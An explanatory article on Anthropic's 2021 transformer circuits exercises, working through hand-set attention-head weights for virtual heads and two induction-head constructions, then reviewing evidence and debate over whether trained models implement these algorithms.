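# Anthropic's transformer circuits exercises and their use in training interpretability researchers

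## What Anthropic published and what a reader needs to know first

The transformer circuits exercises are a short set of pencil-and-paper problems that the AI company Anthropic put online in December 2021. They cover the inner workings of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Each problem describes a simple algorithm, such as copying information from the previous word, and asks the reader to write down the numbers, or weights, that would make a transformer carry it out.

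The problems belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out which algorithms it runs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hope it will help explain the safety problems of present models and anticipate those of future ones.

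### The December 2021 release

The exercises supplement that paper, which appeared on 22 December 2021. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the Anthropic website that hosts both, lists three more items for the same month. One is a playlist of informal talks that Anthropic made for colleagues at other institutions. In *Transformer Circuit Videos*, Anthropic warns viewers to expect rough thinking and possible errors, and the paper has since superseded the first couple of talks. The other two items are the release of PySvelte, a library for making interactive visualisations from Python, and an article describing Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for probing the activity of large models.

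In the exercises, the reader starts from an algorithm and supplies weights that implement it, whereas in the paper the researchers start from small models they have trained and work out what the weights do. The exercises involve no code and no model to train or inspect, and a reader who finishes them will not have re-derived the paper's findings about trained models.

The reason Anthropic gives on the page for the exercises is that its researchers found it helpful to write out individual weights. Doing so let them check that they understood the whole mechanism down to single parameters, without "blurring over any confusions". Elhage and colleagues call the exercises a "companion problem set" that helped them build intuition for attention heads, and the one-line description on the Anthropic home page is much the same. None of these statements mentions training new researchers, though Anthropic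 does say on the home page that it hopes the extra resources will be useful.

The closest evidence of a teaching purpose is a later blog post by Nelson Elhage, a lead author of the paper. In *Transformers for software engineers*, on the blog Made of Bugs, Elhage explains the transformer to programmers moving into machine learning and refers them to the exercises for one detail, the arithmetic of token positions. The exercises seem to have become onboarding material only after they were published.

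### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. At each position in a text, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

While computing a prediction, the model keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's entry in the embedding, a lookup table that covers the whole vocabulary. Each layer reads from the vector and adds to it, and a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into scores for the next token. The vector has 12,288 numbers in GPT-3, typically 768 in the paper's small models, and 16 in the first exercise, which is few enough to write the matrices out by hand.

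Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat it as a communication channel. One layer can write along certain directions of the vector (a subspace), and a much later layer can read those directions and ignore the rest. No single coordinate has a special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Exercises that refer to "dimensions 0-3" use those axes for convenience. In a trained model, the same information could lie along any set of directions.

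In a standard transformer, MLP (feed-forward) layers process information within one position, and attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The 2021 paper mostly studies attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers, and the exercises cover only attention. This is a large simplification, because by the paper's count MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The paper also leaves out two smaller components. Omitting biases (constant offsets) loses nothing, because a residual stream dimension that always equals one can replace them. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer reads it, can be merged into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that varies from token to token.

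Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so a model needs some way to represent position. The original 2017 transformer added sine and cosine waves of various frequencies to each token's vector, which puts position information in the residual stream, where any layer can use it. Rotary attention, a later method, introduces position only when a head compares two tokens. Readers need to know both methods for the exercises, because an algorithm that copies position vectors from token to token works only with the first.

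### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, units that move information from earlier tokens to the present one. Four matrices define a head: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O (the exercises mostly write W_out for W_O). Let x_i be the residual stream vector of token i. The head first computes three shorter vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

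Their length is the head dimension, 64 in most of the paper's models and 4 in the first exercise. To decide how much token i attends to token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key. It does this for the present token and every earlier one, never for later ones. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m),  with m running over all tokens up to i

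Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If three tokens score 4, 0 and 0, the first gets about 96 per cent of the attention and the other two get under 2 per cent each. A head can therefore put nearly all its attention on one token if its weights make that token's score large enough.

Finally the head averages the value vectors with these weights, and W_O expands the result back to the full width of the residual stream:

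h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

The model adds this output to the vector of token i.

Textbooks and program code usually present all the heads of a layer together. They stack the heads' averaged value vectors (call them r_1, r_2 and so on) into one long vector and multiply it by one wide output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the wide matrix is just the heads' separate output matrices side by side, so that for two heads

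[W_O^1, W_O^2] · [r_1; r_2] = W_O^1 r_1 + W_O^2 r_2

where the superscripts number the heads. The stacked form runs faster on a computer, but it computes a plain sum. Heads in the same layer all read the same residual stream, and none of them receives another's output before the layer is finished. One can therefore study or build a single head as if the others in its layer were absent. Heads in different layers are another matter, since a later head may read what an earlier one wrote.

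### The warm-up questions

The problem set opens with seven questions. In the first two, the reader describes the transformer and a single head, as above. The answers to the other five follow from the formulas.

In an attention head, W_V selects the subspace that the head reads from the attended token, and W_O selects the subspace that it writes to at the present token. Multiplying the attended token's vector by the product W_O W_V gives the vector that arrives at the present token when the head attends only to that one token. For example, suppose the residual stream has four numbers and the head dimension is one. If W_V is the row (1, 0, 0, 0) and W_O is the column (0, 0, 1, 0), their product is a four-by-four matrix with a single 1, in row 2 and column 0 (counting from zero, as the exercises do), and zeros elsewhere. This head copies dimension 0 of the attended token into dimension 2 of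 the present one.

The matrices W_Q and W_K determine where an attention head attends. The values don't affect the attention scores, and the queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights.

*How can one write a head with two matrices in place of four?* Substituting the definitions of query and key into the dot product gives a score of x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j, where the raised T marks a transpose. The matrices W_Q and W_K now appear only as a product, and so do W_O and W_V:

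A = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x),  h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The product W_Q^T W_K is the QK circuit, which determines which tokens a head attends to. The product W_O W_V, called W_net in the exercises, is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies and where it writes it. Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, still describes every head by these two matrices in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

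Rewriting a head this way also shows which features of its weights affect its behavior. Rotating a head's queries and keys by the same amount leaves every dot product unchanged, so two heads with different entries in W_Q and W_K can behave identically. Anthropic notes this beside its solutions, which give only the most straightforward of many equivalent answers. To check an answer, a reader should compare the products of the weight matrices.

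The two-matrix form is useful for reasoning about a model but impractical for running one. On Made of Bugs, Elhage gives formulas for the number of multiplications each version needs. For GPT-3's dimensions and a text of 2,048 tokens, those formulas show that the two-matrix version needs about 1,900 times as many, because it repeats the computationally intensive matrix products for every pair of tokens.

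The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Both circuits are square matrices as wide as the residual stream, but each is a product that passes through a space no larger than the head dimension, so its rank cannot exceed that dimension. In the paper's typical models, each circuit is a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64. In the first exercise, each is 16-by-16 with rank at most 4. A head can therefore carry only a small part of a token's vector to another position, and anyone who sets its weights by hand has to choose how to use those few dimensions.

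*What do W_V^2 W_out^1 and its singular values show about whether head 2 reads the output of head 1?* Head 1 is in an earlier layer than head 2. W_out^1 writes head 1's result into the residual stream, and W_V^2 reads from the stream to form head 2's values, so their product directly connects the two heads. If the product is zero, head 2 moves nothing that head 1 wrote. If it is nonzero, head 2 can pass on information that head 1 has already moved, and the pair acts as a virtual attention head. Replacing W_V^2 with W_K^2 or W_Q^2 tests whether head 1 influences where head 2 attends. With W_K^2, this is K-composition, in which a later head builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote.

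The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Here, the number of nonzero singular values is the number of separate channels from head 1 to head 2, and each value is the strength of its channel. If both heads have dimension 4 and head 2 picks up exactly one of the four numbers head 1 wrote, at full strength, the singular values are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

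The absolute size of the connection's singular values can mislead, because doubling W_out^1 while halving W_V^1 doubles all of them without changing head 1. Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem when they measure composition in trained models. They multiply the complete OV circuits of the two heads, take the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared singular values), and divide by the norm of each circuit. By default they also subtract the value that random matrices of the same shape would give.

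Reversing a matrix product from AB to BA preserves its non-zero eigenvalues but generally changes its singular values. Anthropic's library used the reversed order as a shortcut for computing the norm, which put wrong numbers into one of the paper's diagrams. The team later published a correction.

### Induction heads and the three exercises

Two of the three exercises involve building an induction head, a head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. This works for any pair of tokens, unlike a memorised table of common word pairs. It is a simple form of in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the same text.

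The 2021 paper introduced the term "induction head" somewhat loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined it more strictly, by a test of behaviour. They show the model a sequence of random tokens, repeat the sequence, and look for heads that attend to the token that came next the first time and make it more likely. They use random tokens because, in ordinary text, a head that copies any earlier word that plausibly fits could also pass. Trained heads meet the definition to varying degrees, but Olsson and colleagues found a clear subset that scores far above chance.

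The definition concerns only behaviour, so more than one mechanism can satisfy it, and the reader builds two in the problem set. Exercise 1 has four parts and prepares the reader with a virtual attention head that looks two tokens back. In the six parts of Exercise 2, the reader builds an induction head by pointer arithmetic, which treats a token's position vector as an address that heads can copy and shift. In Exercise 3, a single question, the reader builds an induction head that works by K-composition with a previous-token head (one that attends to the token just before the present one), as a model with rotary attention would need.

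Some of the harder parts of Exercise 2 come with hints, such as a suggestion to think about a two-dimensional rotation matrix. The page ends with solutions to Exercises 1 and 2, including short explanations and a reminder that one part of Exercise 1 has many correct answers.

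## The three exercises worked through

### Exercise 1: a virtual head that looks two tokens back

Exercise 1 starts with two heads that both attend to the previous token, head 1 in the first layer and head 2 in the second. The reader has to make the pair also carry one number from two tokens back, without adding a third head. In this exercise, W_V is a 4-by-16 matrix and W_out is a 16-by-4 matrix.

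In part (a), head 1 copies dimensions 0-3 of the previous token into dimensions 8-11 of the present one. In part (b), head 2 copies three further dimensions of the previous token, plus one that head 1 has written. Dimensions 4, 5, 6 and 8 will do, and head 2 can write them to 12-15. Parts (c) and (d) ask for the products. Every matrix consists of zeros and a few 1s:

| Matrix | Where the 1s are (row, column) |
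|---|---|
| W_V^1 | (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) |
| W_out^1 | (8,0), (9,1), (10,2), (11,3) |
| W_V^2 | (0,4), (1,5), (2,6), (3,8) |
| W_out^2 | (12,0), (13,1), (14,2), (15,3) |
| W_net^1 = W_out^1 W_V^1 | (8,0), (9,1), (10,2), (11,3) |
| W_net^2 = W_out^2 W_V^2 | (12,4), (13,5), (14,6), (15,8) |
| W_net^2 W_net^1 (two-token copy) | (15,0) |
| W_net^2 + W_net^1 (one-token copy) | all eight from the two W_net rows |

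Let x_i be the vector of token i before the first layer. If both heads put all their attention on the previous token, the vector after the second layer is

x_i + (W_net^1 + W_net^2) x_(i−1) + W_net^2 W_net^1 x_(i−2)

The last term is the virtual attention head. Its matrix has a single 1, so dimension 0 of the token two back arrives in dimension 15 of the current token. Head 1 moves that value one token forward, into dimension 8, and head 2 moves it one token further, into dimension 15. If the layers were swapped, the product would be W_net^1 W_net^2, which is zero because head 1 reads nothing that head 2 writes.

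Anthropic's remark that the two heads use 7/8 of their capacity for one task and 1/8 for another holds only if dimensions 8-15 start out empty. The one-token matrix has eight 1s, which looks like eight dimensions from the previous token and a ninth from the token before it. But with those dimensions empty, the entry at (15,8) copies nothing from the previous token's original vector. Seven dimensions then come from one token back, and the eighth channel is free for the number from two tokens back. If the embedding had already put something in dimension 8, dimension 15 would receive the sum of the two numbers.

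Attention patterns multiply in the same way as the weights. If each head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the previous token, the virtual head puts 81 per cent on the token two positions back.

An ordinary head has one attention pattern and dozens of dimensions, which is a lot of capacity for a small task such as passing along whether a text is in the first person. Virtual heads are smaller and far more numerous. Two layers of 12 heads have 24 ordinary heads but 144 pairs with one head from each layer. Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back and none that attend two back.

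### Exercise 2: an induction head by pointer arithmetic

In parts (a) to (c), the reader practices controlling where a head attends. The exercise describes a token's content by its coordinates along directions u_0, u_1 and so on, the principal components of the embedding (the directions along which tokens differ most). In (a), the head should attend to tokens with content similar to the present one. W_Q and W_K can be the same matrix, with the first four of these directions as its rows. The score of a pair of tokens is then the dot product of their contents along those directions. The present token's score with itself is the same as its score with any copy. The head can't distinguish tokens that differ only along the fifth direction or beyond. The dot product also increases with vector length, so the contents need to be about equally long for the score to reflect similarity.

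Part (b) does the same for position. The position embedding stores position n as pairs of numbers, (cos αn, sin αn), with a different angle α for each pair. Each pair is a point on a circle, which moves round by α with every token, like the hand of a clock. With two such pairs as the rows of both W_Q and W_K, the score between positions i and j is

cos(α_0(i − j)) + cos(α_1(i − j))

if the embedding gives both pairs length one. The score is highest when j = i, so the head attends to the present position.

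To attend to the previous position instead, as (c) requires, the query has to point at i − 1. Turning every clock hand back by one step does this, and the turn is the same wherever the token stands, so one fixed matrix is enough. W_K stays as it was. In W_Q, each pair of rows is multiplied by the rotation

[cos α, sin α; −sin α, cos α]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The score becomes a sum of terms cos(α(i − 1 − j)), which peaks at j = i − 1.

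With a single pair at α = π/4, an eighth of a turn per token, and W_Q multiplied by 10 to sharpen the softmax, the token at position 5 gives position 4 a score of 10. Positions 3 and 5 score 7.07 each, position 2 scores 0, and earlier ones score less. After the softmax, position 4 has 90 per cent of the attention and its two neighbours have just under 5 per cent each. One pair isn't enough for longer texts because the rotation repeats every eight tokens, so the token at position 12 would attend equally to positions 11 and 3. Adding a second, slower pair distinguishes the two positions.

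The induction head proper begins with (d), where a head has to find earlier copies of the present token while avoiding the token itself. The queries and keys now have eight dimensions. Four hold content, as in (a), and four hold position, as in (b), but with a minus sign on the keys and a factor β on the queries:

score = (content match) − β × (position match)

β sets how strongly the head avoids its own position. It can be too large, because the cosine goes negative half a turn away, where the penalty turns into a bonus. A token there could outscore a true copy without matching at all. With one pair, a content match worth 20 and β = 5, the present token scores 15, an unrelated token gets at most 5, and a copy three tokens back gets about 23.5.

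In (e), this head copies the position of the token it attends to. W_V has the eight largest position directions as its rows, and W_out has eight new directions, v_0 to v_7, as its columns. The new directions keep the copied position separate from the current token's own position. The current token then holds a pointer to its previous occurrence.

Part (f) needs a head in a later layer. Its W_K reads ordinary positions, as in (b). Its W_Q reads the pointer from the v directions and rotates it forward by one step, reversing the rotation in (c). If the pointer encodes position m, the score peaks at j = m + 1, the position of the token that followed the earlier copy. Building a later head's queries from an earlier head's output is called Q-composition.

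#### When the pointer goes wrong

Suppose the current token is at position 6, with earlier copies at positions 1 and 3. With α = π/4 the two copies score the same, so the first head splits its attention evenly between them and writes the average of their hands. That average points to position 2 and is 0.71 times as long as a single hand. Turned forward by one step, it points to 3. The second head should attend to positions 2 and 4, which follow the copies, but it puts about 80 per cent of its attention on position 3 and about 10 per cent on each of the correct positions. Position 3 holds the repeated token, so the head would copy that token.

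Adding more frequencies fixes this. For any set of angles, the second head's score is the average of two curves, one peaking at position 2 and one at position 4. Two broad cosine curves of the same frequency add up to a single hump in the middle. With several frequencies, each curve has a narrower peak, and both peaks remain after averaging. In this example, adding one more pair, with α = 3π/4, is enough. Positions 2 and 4 then score 10, every other position scores 0 or less, and the head divides its attention between the two correct positions.

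Another remedy is to encode positions differently. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of hand-set transformer weights, describes several ways to look up a token by its position. If each position has its own coordinate, the average of two positions is half of each and the two don't blur together, but the residual stream needs as many dimensions as the longest text has tokens. If positions are instead random vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another, the width only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. The *Cookbook* also breaks ties by adding a tiny bias to the attention scores that depends on position, so that the first head can pick the latest copy and has no pointers to average.

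When a token has no earlier copy, softmax still forces the head to attend somewhere. With the numbers above, the token attends to itself. The pointer then leads to the next position, which the head can't attend to because it lies in the future. As long as the positions don't wrap round, the nearest available token is the current one, so the head copies that. Yang and colleagues specify the same fallback for their own induction head.

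### Exercise 3: an induction head by K-composition

Exercise 3 reverses the division of labour. Head 1 attends by position and copies content, and head 2 then matches content with content. The parts are ready from Exercise 2:

- W_Q^1 and W_K^1 are the matrices of (c), so head 1 attends to the previous token.
- W_V^1 reads the content directions, and W_O^1 writes to new directions w_0 to w_3. Each token now stores its predecessor's content beside its own.
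- W_Q^2 reads the present token's content, as in (a).
- W_K^2 reads the stored predecessor from w_0 to w_3.

The score between tokens i and j then measures how well token i matches the token before j, so it is high exactly where j follows an earlier copy of i. As the exercise is worded, the second head builds both queries and keys from the new subspace, but in this simplest version only the keys use it, which makes this K-composition.

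Take the text START A B C A, where START is a special token that opens every text. Four content dimensions are enough to give each kind of token its own. With matches worth 10, the last A produces these scores:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | START | A | B | C | A |
| Stored predecessor | START | START | A | B | C |
| Score for the last A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

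B gets 99.98 per cent of the attention. Even if the first head is the imperfect previous-token head from (c), which puts about 10 per cent of its attention on tokens other than the previous one, B still gets more than 99.9 per cent.

Without START, the text is A B C A and the first A has no predecessor. Head 1 can only attend to the first A itself at that position, so that A stores A as its own predecessor. When the last A attends to tokens preceded by A, the first A and B match equally well, and each gets half the attention. START removes the false match because the token that stores itself is now START, which no ordinary token resembles. Yang and colleagues instead make their previous-token construction return zero at the first position, using a feed-forward layer, which an attention-only transformer lacks.

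START can also serve as a resting place for attention. In the table's text, C has no earlier copy, so all four tokens it can attend to score 0 and the head spreads its attention evenly over them. A small change to W_K^2 prevents this. The changed matrix reads START's own content as well as the stored predecessor, and gives START half a match with A, B and C. START then scores 5 for every ordinary token. C puts 98 per cent of its attention on START, and the last A still puts more than 99 per cent on B.

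This exercise and Exercise 2 both stop once the head attends to the right token. To turn attention into a prediction, W_V^2 should read the content of A, B and C but not of START, and W_O^2 should write it to directions that the unembedding turns into scores for those same tokens. The head then raises the score of B when it attends to B, and writes nothing when it attends to START. The same two matrices complete the head of Exercise 2(f). Bietti and colleagues use this arrangement for the two-layer induction head in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), where the first head also moves the copied token into a separate subspace.

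Several earlier copies of the current token do much less harm here than in Exercise 2. Head 2 attends to all the tokens that followed them and copies a mixture, so a token that followed two of them counts double. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends the design to longer matches. It gives explicit weights for k first-layer heads, which copy the tokens 1 to k places back, and a single second-layer head that compares all k tokens with the current context. The more of these tokens match, the more weight the following token gets.

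### How position encoding decides between the two

The two algorithms use the same ingredients in opposite places, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out:

| | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 matches by | content | position |
| Head 1 copies | position | content |
| Head 2 matches by | position | content |
| Type of composition | Q-composition | K-composition |

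In Exercise 2, head 1 has to copy a position, and W_V can copy only what is in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues trained their models with sine and cosine position embeddings, but added them just before multiplying by W_Q and W_K. A head in these models can attend by position, but its values contain no position to copy, so parts (a) to (d) would work and part (e) would fail.

Rotary attention has the same effect. It turns each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position and leaves the values alone. A previous-token head is still easy to build by having W_K produce the same vector for every token and W_Q produce that vector turned back by one step. After the rotary turns, the score is again cos(α(i − 1 − j)), as in (c). Barbero and colleagues prove in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that such a head can put as much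 of its attention as one likes on the previous token, up to any fixed text length. They also prove that a lone head with no position encoding can't do this, because it can't tell repeated tokens apart. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that rotary encoding has become the predominant method, so Exercise 3 is the version that carries over to most current models.

A model can recover position without positional encoding. If a head attends evenly to all tokens so far, START's share of the attention at the nth token is 1/n, which determines n. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that one layer with attention and a feed-forward part can write absolute positions into the residual stream. Pointer arithmetic still wouldn't work in the two-layer models of the 2021 paper, because the first layer would have to recover the position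 and the second would have to copy it, so the pointer would be ready only for a third. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs an induction head without positional encoding, using three layers.

### What hand-set weights prove

A working set of weights proves that the architecture can carry out the algorithm, but showing that a smaller model couldn't takes a separate argument. In both exercises, two layers seem necessary because B contains no information about the preceding A until the first layer has run, so the last A would have nothing to match. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*.

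The argument involves two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has to learn the bit at a position only he knows. They combine their symbols into one text, in which each of Alice's bits follows a symbol of Bob's. Bob's symbol is a question mark at the chosen position and 0 elsewhere. A final question mark ends the text, and an induction head at that token would output the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output there is a ratio of sums over the earlier tokens, and Alice can calculate her bits' contribution to those sums without knowing Bob's choice. She sends Bob these partial sums, and he completes the calculation. Her message can't be shorter than k bits, since Bob might want any of them. Its length is proportional to the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision, so that product has to grow at least in proportion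 to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and only the precision has to grow, with the logarithm of the text's length.

Neither kind of proof shows what a model will learn in training. The weights above rely on properties that a person can choose for convenience, such as separate directions for every kind of information and scores large enough to make the softmax sharp. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, might never reach those weights, or might reach a mixture of several mechanisms.

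## Whether trained models do what the exercises build

### The evidence in the 2021 paper

In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues found the algorithm of Exercise 3 in a trained two-layer attention-only model. One first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads build their keys from its output. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the second-layer heads often attended to the token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. When there was no earlier copy, they attended to START and did nothing.

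The researchers also gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, because one famous paragraph isn't enough to establish how a head behaves in general. The heads still attended to the right tokens.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. Multiplying out a head's OV circuit from embedding to unembedding gives a matrix of how attending to one token changes each token's score. If the head copies, attending to a token should mostly raise that token's own score. Tracing the QK circuit back through the previous-token head gives a similar matrix, which should mostly match tokens with themselves. They summarised both matrices by their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue marks a mixture of tokens that raises the scores of that same mixture, and a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices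 were extremely skewed towards positive values.

The researchers chose these heads for the size of their K-composition, which doesn't determine its sign, so the result isn't circular. They acknowledge that the result doesn't prove that the heads copy. For instance, the matrix [−1, 3; −2, 4] has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the −1 in its top-left corner means that the first token lowers its own score.

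Virtual attention heads, the subject of Exercise 1, mattered little in this model. To measure their effect, the researchers recorded every attention pattern and then reran the model with those patterns fixed. They first kept all the heads' outputs out of the residual stream. Next they added the outputs the heads produce when reading only the embeddings, and finally those they produce when also reading each other's outputs. The last step barely improved the loss (the model's prediction error), but the researchers suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

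The bug in Anthropic's matrix library made the model look simpler than it was. The faulty code measured how much a later head's queries draw on the subspace an earlier head writes to. A textbook induction head scores high on that measure, but most other composition doesn't show up. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head matters as much as before, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The original text had mentioned such heads in other two-layer models and suggested that they let an induction head match more than one token.

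### How much the textbook algorithm explains

A head can pass all these tests and still do much that the textbook algorithm omits. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used causal scrubbing to measure how much. This method takes all the activity that is irrelevant according to an explanation, replaces it with activity from another text, and records how much performance remains.

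Their model had two attention-only layers of 8 heads each and, like the models of the 2021 paper, added positions to queries and keys but not to values. From the attention patterns, they identified two induction heads and one previous-token head. They tested the model on web text, at tokens where a simple induction rule predicts better than a table of word pairs. The loss on these tokens was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they ran the induction heads on a different text than the rest of the model. They scored each explanation by the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovered.

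The textbook account is the algorithm of Exercise 3: queries come from the current token's embedding, keys from what the previous-token head copied, and values from the attended token's embedding. The researchers tested these claims singly and then together, and went on to test four refined accounts (figures are percentages of the gap restored):

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
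|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also uses the real attention of four first-layer heads | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Replaces that real attention with a simple rule, for queries only | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The full textbook account leaves the loss at about 0.194, much closer to the damaged model's loss than to the intact model's. The researchers had asked some of the people behind the 2022 induction-heads paper to guess the figure, and their guesses were roughly right.

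First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes the token's vector in a predictable way before the second layer reads it. The induction heads have presumably adapted to this change. Including its average effect accounts for the rise from 35 to 62 per cent. With three tokens, an induction head can also attend more strongly to places where two consecutive tokens match, as in X A B … X A.

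The researchers reached 91 per cent only by using the actual attention patterns of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to every copy of the current token, without specifying what those patterns are. The 86 per cent account is more specific and treats the three heads as if they attended only to the current token. All copies of a token have the same embedding, so a first-layer head that attends to several of them writes the same output either way.

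Part of what remained came from the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it skips from "ve" back to "I". It also behaves unusually around full stops, "to", "a" and "an". Crudely sorting positions into typical and atypical brought the total to 89 per cent.

These figures come from one small model and from tokens chosen to favour induction. On all tokens, the same accounts restored less. Most of the refinements describe a more elaborate way of matching and copying, so the figures don't show that 65 per cent of what the heads do is unrelated to induction. The post *some common confusion about induction heads* calls the textbook circuit probably the best short description of these heads. It leaves open whether that description is mostly true with details missing or covers only a small part of what they do.

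### Whether the idealised algorithm misleads learners

Neel Nanda, one of the main contributors to the 2021 paper, recommends it to newcomers in an annotated reading list. In the comments, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected that many people think the evidence for the induction-head hypothesis is much stronger than it is. Nanda replied that the paper teaches a valuable way of thinking about the parts of a transformer, even if it somewhat overclaims. On this view, the strict induction head is a good example of what attention can implement, whether or not it accurately describes the trained model. Shlegeris agreed that thinking through the idealised algorithm is healthy, but wanted readers to know that it is only a small part of what those heads do.

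The current version of the list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, includes a caveat, credited to "Buck", that the paper somewhat overstates how fully anyone can understand tiny attention-only models. The advice in the same entry is to study the induction circuit closely and to skim or skip the eigenvalues. Someone who follows it will know the algorithm well but pass over part of the evidence that trained weights carry it out.

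The scrubbing results support Shlegeris's view of the strict algorithm, which doesn't account for nearly two thirds of the effect. Nanda's defence fits the exercises better than the paper, because the exercises are only about what a set of weights could do.

### The dispute over skip-trigrams

Shlegeris also objected to the paper's account of one-layer models. Elhage and colleagues describe these models as a table of word pairs (bigrams) plus a collection of skip-trigrams, which they say can be read off the QK and OV circuits. In a skip-trigram, an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more likely, as "keep … in" does for "mind".

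Shlegeris's counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. Suppose that each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to the score of T over F, and that the model predicts T when the total passes some threshold. For the two strings that end in T, A + C and B + D must both be above the threshold, so the four amounts must total more than twice the threshold. For the two that end in F, A + D and B + C must both be below it, so the same four amounts must total less than twice the threshold. These requirements contradict each other, so no set of skip-trigrams can predict the last letter of all four strings.

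One attention layer with two heads can output T for A with C or B with D, and F for A with D or B with C, because softmax makes tokens compete for attention. The first head attends to B whenever B is present, and writes nothing. If B is absent, it attends to C or D, and writes T for C and F for D. The second head attends to A whenever A is present, and writes nothing. If A is absent, it attends to C or D, and writes F for C and T for D. Exercise 3 relies on the same competition when it uses START as a resting place for attention.

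Shlegeris concluded that one can't interpret such a head from its weights without knowing what text it will run on. A head might, for example, attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing when it does, which would switch off all its other skip-trigrams in code. Someone reading those skip-trigrams off the weights wouldn't know that they are inactive there.

One of the paper's authors replied that the example shows skip-trigrams competing, and that they are still the right units, just as a protein keeps its affinity for another even when a third binds more strongly and blocks it. The author admitted not having realised that competition could produce this behaviour, but had the opposite worry about relying on particular kinds of text. An early look at how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions, had found neat patterns. The explanation failed on the full range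 of training text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

The counterexample is mathematically sound, and the paper notes in passing that attention to one token depends on all the others. It is less certain how much the counterexample matters in practice. Participants in REMIX, a Redwood research programme, found that bigrams and skip-trigrams describe a trained one-layer model somewhat but not excellently.

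In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models on a task where the input is two names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model must output the other. A one-layer model with two heads learned this perfectly, while a model with a single head could only split its guess between the two names. Adhikari's argument that skip-trigrams couldn't solve the task holds only if they ignore position. If a name gains one point for appearing in either of the first two places and loses one for appearing in the third, the correct name always scores higher.

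### What newer experiments add

Work from 2025 and 2026 narrows the gap for small models trained on simple tasks, but much less for language models.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows that training can reach the textbook solution. It follows a small model as it learns a pure match-and-copy task. By step 200 the loss has dropped, the first-layer heads attend to the previous token, and the second-layer heads attend to the token after the match. At step 120 no head did either. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a fairly simple, readable structure in the weight matrices of trained induction heads. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head's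 emergence, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the text length.

In language models, the training data and settings affect when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predict when this happens from batch size and context length alone, regardless of model size. Whether the heads form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the data and how reliably the first token in a pair predicts the second.

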